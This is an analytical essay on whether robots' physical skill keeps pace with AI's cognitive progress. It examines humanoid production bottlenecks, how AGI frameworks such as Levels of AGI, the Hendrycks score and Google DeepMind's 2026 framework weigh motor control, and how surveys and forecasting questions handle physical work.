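| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The first delay is building factories. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China when funding is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

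The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force. A typical humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation uses six of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million a year. That is enough for

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

if no other industry bought any. This is about 30 times as many humanoids as manufacturers made in 2025. More dexterous hands could make the shortage worse, since some designs have about 50 actuators in each hand.

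Epoch AI checked its estimates against cases such as American tank production in the Second World War and drone production during the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, yearly growth factors rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times their earlier level. From these cases, Epoch AI estimated that production of humanoid robots would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, which is higher than its estimate based on factories and parts.

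The estimates assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and that robots don't help build robots. In the situation Second Thoughts describes, AI could do much of the engineering and management, so production might grow faster. Builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

These figures are needed to forecast jobs for cleaners, but not for Nilsson's revised employment test, which measures only whether machines can do the jobs. Billions of people do physical work, and even 10 million new humanoids a year would take a long time to replace most of them.

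### Can planning be separated from movement?

If planning can be handled separately from movement, every improvement in general models can help robots as soon as someone connects the new model as the planner. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should concentrate on tasks that take five to ten minutes. He expects companies that make general AI to solve planning over longer periods.

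ER 2 gives him some support. The same planner could direct a person, a real robot and a simulated one, and outperformed its predecessor with all three. Engineers also divide the work below the planner. In *CLIFT* (2026), an action model sets a humanoid's walking speed and direction and the targets for its arms and hands. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, keeps it balanced.

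Understanding AI expresses doubt that planning can be cleanly separated from physical work, because people often learn something during a small step that changes the whole plan. Someone sanding a door may feel that the wood is rotten and decide to replace it. A planner that receives only camera images, or a report that the sanding is finished, might go on to painting.

Timing is another difficulty. The action model in *CLIFT* chooses 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only afterwards. If a cup starts to slip after 0.2 seconds, the model can't choose a new grip for another 1.4 seconds. Planners are slower still. According to Utomo, ER 2's live video service accepts at most one image a second. In tests of finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, that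 error would mean pouring almost 50 millilitres too much or too little.

The action model therefore has to do some planning itself. When a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 1.5 dropped a water bottle near its other hand, the action model wrote itself a new instruction to pick the bottle up with that hand. The planner didn't have to make this small decision, but the model responsible for movement had to reason about what had gone wrong.

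Separating planning from physical skill seems realistic for jobs such as clearing a table, where each step has a visible end and most mistakes leave time to correct them. It is much less realistic for repairs, nursing and untangling laundry, where workers learn what to do next largely by touch. Better planners would speed up robots' progress in the first kind of work well before the second.

### Signs of strong or weak carry-over

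ER 2 scored 14 points higher with human operators than with robots' own action models. If that difference closes as general models improve, their progress is helping robots with movement as well as planning. But if a future planner scores 95 percent with a person at the controls and still only 65 percent with a robot, only planning has benefited.

Single-step tasks, such as screwing in a bulb, would show this even more clearly. Researchers could build action models on general models of different strength, as *VLM4VLA* (2026) did with nine open models, and give them the same robot training. Carry-over would be strong if the better general models consistently produced better movement, and weak if their scores in mathematics and language made no difference. It would also be a good sign if new tasks required steadily fewer hours of demonstration, provided this held for cloth and liquids as well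 as blocks.

An agent that built its own simulator, trained a robot in it and got a real machine to do an unfamiliar chore without an engineer's help would be strong evidence that AI-written training works. If intellectual progress carries over strongly to robots, the time between a first demonstration and months of unattended work should then shrink. If that step still took ten years after AI had taken over most of the engineering, slow software development could not have been the main cause of the delay.

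A cheaper test would be to run Project Fetch again. A general model that brought the ball back as quickly as it connected the camera would have learned to correct its movements while the ball was still rolling. The same model should then try to wash a wine glass, because clumsy handling that wouldn't damage a beach ball could break the glass.

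## Scores that measure the mind and leave out the body

The best-known numerical score of progress toward AGI does not cover handling objects, so a general model that learned to wash a wine glass would gain nothing on it. Designers of such measures have to decide whether to include physical skill. A 2023 framework from Google DeepMind treats it as optional, and a 2025 score from a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety leaves it out. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework includes motor control in its list of cognitive abilities.

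### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. These are the levels above zero, which means no AI:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
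| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

From Level 2 up, systems are compared with adults who already have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent and literate in English. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of "non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of September 2023 at Level 1. They kept that rating when they revised the paper in September 2025, though it is now only of historical interest.

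"Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks because most definitions of AGI concentrate on cognitive ones and because robots seem to lag behind other AI. The paper acknowledges that if a system needs a body to learn about the world, embodiment would be critical to some paths to AGI. It concludes that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI.

The reply about embodiment is sound. A music student may have to play an instrument to understand harmony, but an examiner can still test that understanding with a written paper. The two reasons for leaving out physical tasks are weaker. A word's usual meaning isn't necessarily a good one, and one of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed, Gary Marcus's, includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Machines' lag in physical tasks could just as well be a reason to include them, since a measure of progress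 is most useful where machines still fall short.

The framework also has no way to record the extra generality that physical skill adds. A system that reasons at Level 2 and can cook gets the same rating as one that reasons at Level 2 and can't. The framework counts physical skill only in narrow systems, which do only one kind of task. Morris and colleagues would place a fully self-driving car at Level 4 or 5 among these systems.

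Leaving out physical tasks makes a large difference to whether a system counts as an AGI. Morris and colleagues write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. If physical tasks counted, failing to make a bed might be enough to rule out every current language model. Morris and colleagues have not decided what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 percent.

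### Ten domains at 10 percent each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a score for measuring progress toward AGI. They define AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They choose which abilities to include using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human abilities into broad and narrow groups. Psychologists derived the theory from a century of research on which test results tend to go together.

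Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains, each worth 10 percent, and described tasks for each one. Anyone can put the tasks to an AI system and grade the answers by hand. A total of 100 percent means AGI. They published scores for two of OpenAI's models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
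| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are also out of date. The Hendrycks and colleagues website lists no model later than GPT-5. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) still had to use the GPT-5 figures in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, their study of how relying on AI might change people's reasoning.

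A new total score would leave out much of the progress since GPT-5. GPT-5 already got full marks in mathematics because the tasks only go up to the level of a well-educated adult, so even a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis could not score higher in that domain. Any increase over GPT-5's total would have to come mostly from memory, vision, hearing, speed and reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skill and touch out of their score because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They also distinguish AGI from what they call Replacement AI, which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They consider physical work under this separate term but don't score it. Marcus, who had earlier proposed the test of cooking in any kitchen, co-wrote the paper.

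The score covers knowledge of the physical world but not physical skill. The questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. A system may also have to pick the path a zip should follow around a suitcase, or notice that a video shows something physically impossible.

People who quote the total can easily forget this limit. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that 100 percent on this score "represents the human level" and that GPT-5 scored 57 percent. It mentions physical abilities, such as making a sandwich, only in parentheses. A reader could wrongly conclude that GPT-5 had more than half of a person's abilities, although the score covers only ten cognitive domains.

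### Abilities in the theory but not in the score

CHC theory does not itself exclude the body. Jolakoski and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 broad abilities that the psychologist Kevin McGrew published in 2009. It includes these five:

- tactile abilities, which concern touch
- kinesthetic abilities, which concern sensing the position and movement of one's own body
- psychomotor abilities, such as coordination and precise movement
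- psychomotor speed, or how fast someone can make such movements
- olfactory abilities, which concern smell

None of the five is a domain in the Hendrycks score. Jolakoski and colleagues write that the score drops six "physical or sensory" abilities, but the sixth on their list is specialised knowledge of a subject, which is neither physical nor sensory. The remaining ten abilities don't match the ten domains one to one, because Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combine quick thinking and quick reactions into a single speed domain.

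In their limitations section, Hendrycks and colleagues say that "alternative frameworks" propose kinesthetic abilities, and they cite Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. But according to McGrew's list, their own framework includes these abilities too. McGrew is one of their co-authors, so they knew of the list and chose to leave these abilities out of the score, though the theory did not require it.

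One could defend leaving physical skill out of the Hendrycks score by arguing that some human abilities are less central to intelligence than others. CHC theory measures this by g-loading, which is how strongly an ability correlates with general intelligence across many people. But the Hendrycks score doesn't use g-loading to decide what to include. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that processing speed has a lower g-loading than reasoning, yet speed still gets its full 10 percent.

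Other researchers have used the same theory and given the body far more weight. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a measure of how general a model is, as part of judging whether it works enough like a human mind to help explain one. The measure has four cognitive domains and one for sensory and motor abilities. Each domain gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is

generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensory and motor score.

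A system with every cognitive ability and no sensory or motor ability can therefore score no higher than 0.5. The stated reason for this weighting is evidence that embodiment is central to human cognition. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) applies the same division to programs that interpret analogies and metaphors.

This measure also has an unclear boundary, because visual processing appears both as a cognitive domain and within the sensory and motor group. If a model that can see but not move gets half credit for that group, its total rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The measure was designed to explain human minds, so its half weight for physical ability is not a recommendation for tracking progress toward AGI. But it does show that two measures based on CHC theory can differ widely in the weight they give physical ability, from none of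 the score to half of it.

### Reaction times and mouse pointers

The Hendrycks score includes some abilities that people exercise with their bodies. Its speed domain consists of ten tests worth 1 percent each. One measures how quickly a system responds to a signal, and another measures how quickly it chooses the right response to one of several signals. A third, pointer fluency, measures how many circles it can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5 got zero on all three. Its 3 points for speed came from the reading, writing and arithmetic tests.

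Drawing circles with a mouse takes a person some hand control, but a computer program can do it by sending a series of coordinates. Part of the hearing domain, worth 3 percent, covers how natural a system's voice sounds. Software also produces speech directly, without coordinating lips, tongue and breath as people do.

In practice, then, the boundary separates what a computer can output by itself from what needs a machine that moves. This is sensible for judging office work, which people do by pointing, typing and talking. It fits less well with the stated aim of measuring the mind and ignoring the equipment, because reaction time depends heavily on equipment. If a company moved an unchanged model to faster chips, the model's speed score could rise.

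*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) treats speed as only partly cognitive, since it also depends on hardware and the network, and so doesn't include it among its cognitive faculties. The paper still recommends measuring speed, because a driverless car has to spot a hazard in time to avoid it.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

Burnell and colleagues wrote their framework at Google DeepMind, and several of them also worked on *Levels of AGI*. They list ten faculties, eight of which are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

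Burnell and colleagues classify motor control under generation, the ability to produce outputs, alongside computer control and tool use. They define motor control as the ability "to control a body or robotic actuators." They also include learning a skill through practice and remembering how to perform it. Their framework for measuring cognition therefore includes motor control, which *Levels of AGI* made optional and Hendrycks and colleagues left out.

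Burnell and colleagues break sight and hearing down into abilities such as judging depth and locating a sound, but cover touch, smell and the sense of temperature in one paragraph. They think these last three senses could be highly useful for cooking or manufacturing, but don't include them in detail in this first version of the framework because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. A tester who followed the framework would therefore have to measure how well a system controls a hand without a detailed method for measuring what it feels through the hand.

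The framework compares AI systems with people in three steps:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent party should check them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the adult population with at least the equivalent of a high-school education.
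3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

A system that scored above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the people on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile throughout would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems and give no results for real ones.

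The choice of sample would matter a lot for physical skills. Most adults can't plaster a wall, so a robot that did it badly might still beat most of a general sample. *Levels of AGI* would compare it only with people who can plaster. For peeling an orange, which nearly everyone can do, the two comparisons would give much the same result.

Even when motor control is on the list, an overall score can hide a low result on it. Each faculty needs an overall score, and the simplest method Burnell and colleagues suggest is to combine the results of its tasks. Suppose testers average five parts of generation equally: text, speech, computer control, tool use and motor control. A system that scores 95 on the first four and zero on motor control averages 76, which is above the human median for generation if the median person in the sample averages 70.

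### Is motor control a matter of hardware?

Physical work involves deciding what to do, choosing the forces and movements to do it, and having a machine that can carry them out. Hendrycks and colleagues include only the first. They leave out the rest because they don't want to measure actuators, which is a good reason to exclude the machine but not the choice of movements, since a robot's software makes that choice.

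Some failures do come from the hardware, like the gripper that was too wide for a shirt sleeve. Others come from how the robot is controlled. In those cases, the same hardware succeeds when a person operates it remotely or when it runs a better program, as with the robot dog that fetched its ball.

Burnell and colleagues make a related distinction between deciding which output to produce and producing it well, which they think are at least partly separate abilities. They class motor control as part of producing an output, but they count both abilities as cognitive. Forming a grammatical sentence is also part of producing an output, and nobody proposes to leave it out of a test of intelligence because the speaker must first decide what to say.

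Testers already separate hardware from processing when they measure vision. They give every system the same picture, so the quality of its camera doesn't matter. They could test touch and motor control in a similar way, so that better hardware wouldn't raise a system's score. For touch, they could supply recorded pressure readings from a robot's fingertips and ask whether the glass it is holding is slipping. For motor control, they could give every system the same simulated arm.

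Simulated cloth in such tests would be a poor substitute for real cloth, and a person would control an unfamiliar simulated arm much less well than their own arm. These are practical reasons for leaving motor control out of a score until better tests exist, and they are more convincing than the claim that motor control belongs to the actuators.

A defender of the Hendrycks score could answer that controlling something doesn't make software a mind. Cats can step without the higher brain, and choosing the forces for walking on level ground may take no more thought. This is a fair reason to give little credit for walking on a treadmill. But responding to a simple signal also takes very little thought, and the score gives a point for doing it quickly.

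Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, because the parts of modern AI systems are hard to separate. One drawback, they admit, is that the same model can appear more intelligent with better equipment, as a person might with a calculator. A robot with a better gripper, for example, would score higher on motor control. Their approach is suitable for finding out what a particular robot can do, but to compare the programs that control robots, testers would have to keep the body the same.

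### Adding an eleventh domain

A small calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose someone adds motor control to the Hendrycks score as an eleventh domain, equal in weight to the others. If w is the weight of the new domain, the new total is

(1 − w) × old total + w × motor score.

With eleven equally weighted domains, the motor domain's weight w is 1/11, or about 9 percent. GPT-5 had no body, so its motor score is zero, and its total falls from 57 percent to 57 × 10/11 = 51.8 percent. A system with full marks in the other ten domains would score 90.9 percent.

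Equal weight is only one possibility. The next table keeps the motor score at zero and changes the weight.

| How physical ability counts | Its weight | GPT-5 (2025) | Perfect in the ten domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| One small test, like pointer fluency | 1% | 56.4% | 99% |
| An eleventh equal domain | 9.1% | 51.8% | 90.9% |
| The five omitted bodily and sensory abilities as separate domains | 33.3% | 38% | 66.7% |
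| Half the score, as in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | 50% | 28.5% | 50% |

GPT-5 is the same in every row. Its total falls by half because of how much weight someone has chosen to give physical ability, and that choice is partly the kind of value judgment that critics of AGI definitions have pointed out. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their weights are one possibility among many and chose equal ones to reward breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of claims about AGI, also treats the weights and the rule for combining domains as choices that CHC theory doesn't settle.

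The weight given to physical skill matters less if the question is whether a system is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100 percent, so any weight above zero would keep a system without physical skill from qualifying. But if the pass mark were 90 percent and the domains had equal weights, a system without physical skill would just qualify if it were perfect in the other ten domains.

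Changing the weights of the original ten domains can move the total even more than adding an eleventh. Reynolds argues that equal weighting "isn't neutral", because it amounts to a strong claim that every ability matters equally. He suggests weights based on how central each ability seems to be in people: 14 percent for reasoning, 13 each for general knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8 each for sight and hearing, 7 for each kind of long-term memory, and 6 for speed. These weights raise GPT-5's total by about 7 points, to 63.9 percent, while adding a motor domain on which it scores zero lowers the total by 5.

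The rise conflicts with Reynolds's objection that equal weights are too lenient toward a system that can't store new memories. His own example gives memory storage 7 percent instead of 10, so GPT-5's zero there lowers its total by less. He calls the weights illustrative and recommends publishing the equal-weight total beside a range of alternatives.

The method of combining domain scores also matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the observation that an extreme weakness in one faculty usually impairs a person's overall functioning. An ordinary average can hide such a weakness, but a geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores and takes a root, falls to zero if any score is zero. A system with full marks in ten domains and a zero for motor skill would therefore score zero overall. The more a formula lowers the total for a single weakness, the more the result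 depends on whether physical skill is included.

### Why a profile avoids the problem

Two very different systems could both get 90.9 percent on the eleven-domain score. One could have a perfect score in every cognitive domain but no motor skill, while the other has perfect motor skill but forgets everything it learns as soon as a conversation ends. A law firm would much prefer the first, but it couldn't tell them apart by their total scores.

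A profile lists the results separately, so nobody has to decide how many points of memory a point of motor skill is worth. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile as well as the total, because a system could score 90 percent overall and still have no long-term memory. The same reasoning applies to motor skill. If the profile included it, a law firm could ignore a score of zero, while a care home could reject the system because of it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) takes this approach by giving embodiment its own axis.

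Someone still has to choose the rows of a profile, and people have to agree on which rows must be full before they can use it to judge whether a system is at human level. But people who disagree about this can still use the same results, which they couldn't do if they only had a total.

"Physical capabilities require separate assessment," Reynolds writes. He regards intelligence as a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together under stress, and calls this a homeostatic account, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. He notes that a system could get 95 percent on his weighted score and pass his stability tests, yet lack motor control, a sense of touch and the ability to find its way around a real place. He presents leaving these out as a choice of scope and doesn't argue that physical skill is unimportant.

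Reynolds's theory supports the separation better than the argument about actuators does. He considers an ability central if damaging it makes many others worse. Losing the use of the muscles doesn't seem to have this effect in people, since some children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 can barely move and still reason well. The evidence is less clear for the parts of the brain that control movement, because patients with damage to the cerebellum often have trouble with planning and abstract reasoning.

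Reynolds's tests of stability would be particularly useful for robots. He would retest a system after one day, three days and a week, and also with some of its usual aids removed or the tasks changed. A robot that turned a sock inside out would have to do it again a week later, preferably with a different sock on a different table.

A separate physical assessment would need several rows, because a single row for motor skill would have to average Tiangong Ultra's superhuman sprint with the clumsiness of robots that can't peel an orange without a tool. A buyer would learn far more from separate results for running, stairs and doors, rigid objects, cloth, and work that depends on touch. Those results would also show whether a new model handled cloth better or only ran a little faster.

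## Surveys, forecasts and scales that count physical ability

Most surveys and forecasts that count physical work give a single date for human-level AI that covers both physical and other tasks. That date depends heavily on the wording that defines which tasks count. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, uses "human-level AI" for AI that can do approximately "everything a human can do", which taken literally includes peeling an orange. AI Impacts notes that people often mean something narrower, such as having a person's economically valuable skills or being able to do AI research. People may also disagree about whether cost matters, for example whether a machine counts as human-level at cleaning if it matches a cleaner's skill but costs ten billion dollars a year.

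### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes an AI Impacts survey that 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. All had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", which exists once it is possible, for every occupation, to build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

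Neither definition mentions robots, but human workers lift, drive and sew, so a machine that can't do these things meets neither. This standard was deliberately high. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues designed the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by starting from an older definition that required a machine to carry out only "most human professions" as well as a typical person.

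The table gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in a forum thread in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon (AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The 2023 survey's forecasts predate the robot records and mathematical proofs of 2026.

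### Does physical work explain the gap?

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task in a plumber's day better and more cheaply than the plumber, they could presumably do the plumber's job. In a preprint about the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents might think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical manipulation. Respondents may picture desk work when they read "task" and roofers or nurses when they read "occupation".

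This explanation fits the researchers' forecast that machines would be able to do a surgeon's job only after they could do "every task", which makes no sense if every task includes surgery. It fits less well with their forecast that the job of AI researcher would take even longer, since that job requires hardly any physical skill.

The survey also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common group was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Of these groups, only healthcare involves much skilled work with the hands. This suggests that respondents were not thinking mainly about manual skill, since they would then have been expected to name plumbers and electricians.

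Roboticists' forecasts also suggest that most AI researchers were taking physical tasks into account. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh that asked a very similar question about high-level machine intelligence. The roboticists' median answer was 2065, only four years later than that of other AI experts. If most AI researchers were forgetting about physical tasks, roboticists should have given much later dates.

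So physical work probably explains only part of the gap, and perhaps very little of it. The order of the questions may also contribute. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job may well have led them to give a later date. The wording also differed, since only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

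Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and estimated instead when employers would replace everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar mistake when it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

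### How much the format changes the date

The answers also varied widely with the format of the question, a difference unrelated to physical work. Half the respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and their combined estimate was 17 years. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years, which produced a combined estimate of 34 years.

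*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations and uses the median forecast instead of the average. This gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. It also finds that people report the earlier forecast, for automating every task, far more often than the one for automating every occupation.

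The combined date of 2116 for all occupations does not show how sharply respondents disagreed. When asked about 2080 or 2100, many thought full automation was almost certain by then, while many others thought it almost impossible. The combined date falls between these two groups, and few respondents may believe in it.

### Laundry, running and theorems

The survey also asked when 39 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. These questions test the researchers' judgement about robots better because each describes something observable. The middle column shows the year when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance that the task would be feasible.

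| Milestone | Forecast in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | By 2033 | Not yet demonstrated |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, using a two-legged robot | By 2033 | Probably feasible |
| Wire a new house, given a one-sentence instruction | 2040 | Not yet demonstrated |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Probably feasible |
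| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem without human input | 2050 | Very close, if not already feasible |

The evidence for the 5-kilometre race comes from Lightning, a robot that ran a half marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while Joshua Cheptegei's 5,000-metre track record from 2020 is 12 minutes 35 seconds. Lightning fell and needed help during its run, and its team had rehearsed the course. Still, 5 kilometres is less than a quarter of a half marathon, and a wealthy laboratory could very likely prepare a robot for that distance within a year.

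Robots are further behind at folding laundry. The Gobano robot folded 68 percent as much as a human worker would have, and it folded only white towels, while a shop assistant folds jumpers, shirts and trousers. The robots that Physical Intelligence trained on a T-shirt and other household objects mostly took at least four times as long as a person. The forecast runs to 2033, so it could still prove right.

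The researchers expected robots to fold laundry well before they could win the race, but robots reached the race milestone first. The researchers did notice a difference in the rate of progress. Among respondents who estimated years, the typical forecast for the race moved about three and a half years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the laundry forecast hardly changed.

AI researchers' forecasts were much further off for mathematics. In 2023, thirty-five years after *Mind Children*, they still expected a machine to be able to wire a house before it could regularly prove publishable theorems. OpenAI's 377 results of October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, came nearly two decades ahead of the forecast for theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't quite meet the last milestone because Alpöge guided Claude for months.

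Deciding when AI has reached a milestone is "hard and subjective", according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded earlier milestones from these surveys. For house wiring and laundry, graders also have to guess what a laboratory could do in a year if it tried. But by any reasonable grading, researchers were wrong about the order in which AI would reach the wiring and theorem milestones.

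### A model car on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions that at first seem to isolate the effect of physical skill. One asks about a "weakly general" AI system, which needs no robot, and the other about a "general" system, which has to assemble a model car. The requirements for both are below. Those for the general question come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site.

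| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Get 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Get at least 75% in every subject of a broad question-and-answer test, and 90% on average |
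| Programming | None | Solve 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Video games | Learn to explore every room of *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | None |
| Robotics | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 |

In early December 2026, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030. The latest available estimate for a weakly general system, from late October, was 3 September 2027. On the same day in October, the Metaculus estimate for a general system was 8 November 2030, three years and two months later.

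The gap had been much wider a year earlier, at almost six years. In late October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) gave estimates of 17 October 2027 for a weakly general system and June 2033 for a general one. Over the following year, the date for the weakly general system moved by only six weeks, while the date for the general system moved earlier by more than two and a half years. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots or about the harder Turing test, but the dates alone don't show which.

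For the same reason, the three-year gap doesn't measure how long robots are expected to lag. The general question also has a much harder conversation test and adds programming. Its knowledge test is now easy for leading models, so the Turing test and the car task probably account for most of the delay. The weakly general question's SAT requirement allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but AI companies seldom disclose what that data contains. If this makes the forecast date for the weaker system later, the gap understates the delay from the harder requirements.

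Metaculus could isolate the effect of robotics by adding a third question that keeps every requirement of the general one except assembling the model car. The gap between the forecast dates for these two questions would show how much time forecasters think the car requirement adds.

### How demanding is the car?

Given "appropriate actuators", the system has to build the car autonomously from instructions a person could read. This wording partly separates the robot's control from its body, because the system's makers can choose whatever hands suit the job. The system must also be unified enough to report its progress and identify parts while it works, so a company can't just pair a chatbot with an unrelated assembly robot.

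The Metaculus question requires only one success, however. Suppose the model car takes 200 steps to build and a robot completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time, but can't fix its mistakes. It would finish the car in about 13 percent of attempts, which is far too low for a factory but enough to meet the question's requirement. The question can also resolve without anyone building the car, if developers credibly state that an existing system meets all the requirements or a committee of three decides that it does.

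On internet forums, some people who follow these forecasts object that the requirement could delay a positive answer until long after AI has transformed the economy, because a system that did all knowledge work but couldn't control a robot would fail. They accept that some reasonable definitions of AGI include manual skill, but think a system that fails only the car task would still be enormously important. Others complain that both questions use short tasks, so a system might pass every task but still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. They also suspect that many forecasters ignore the detailed requirements and predict when AI will match their own idea of AGI.

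The opposite complaint is that the general question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets traders bet on whether the system that satisfies the Metaculus question will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. Traders put the chance at 76 percent, but the market is tiny and depends on one person's opinion. Its creator worries that a rigid system that can't develop truly new abilities could still meet the requirements.

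Both complaints can be right. Building one car is weak evidence that a robot can do physical work in general, and failing to build it is almost no evidence about whether AI can replace accountants. The requirement makes sense for someone who wants the definition of AGI to include modest dexterity, but it doesn't measure either office work or manual work well.

### A forecast that leaves out physical jobs

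Leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI doesn't necessarily make the forecast date earlier. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI defined by "every primarily non-physical occupation". In each one, the system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

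The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, gave 2047.

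The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The 20 percent chance that it doesn't lowers the experts' forecast to roughly 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 50) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 75), so the probability reaches 50 percent between those years.

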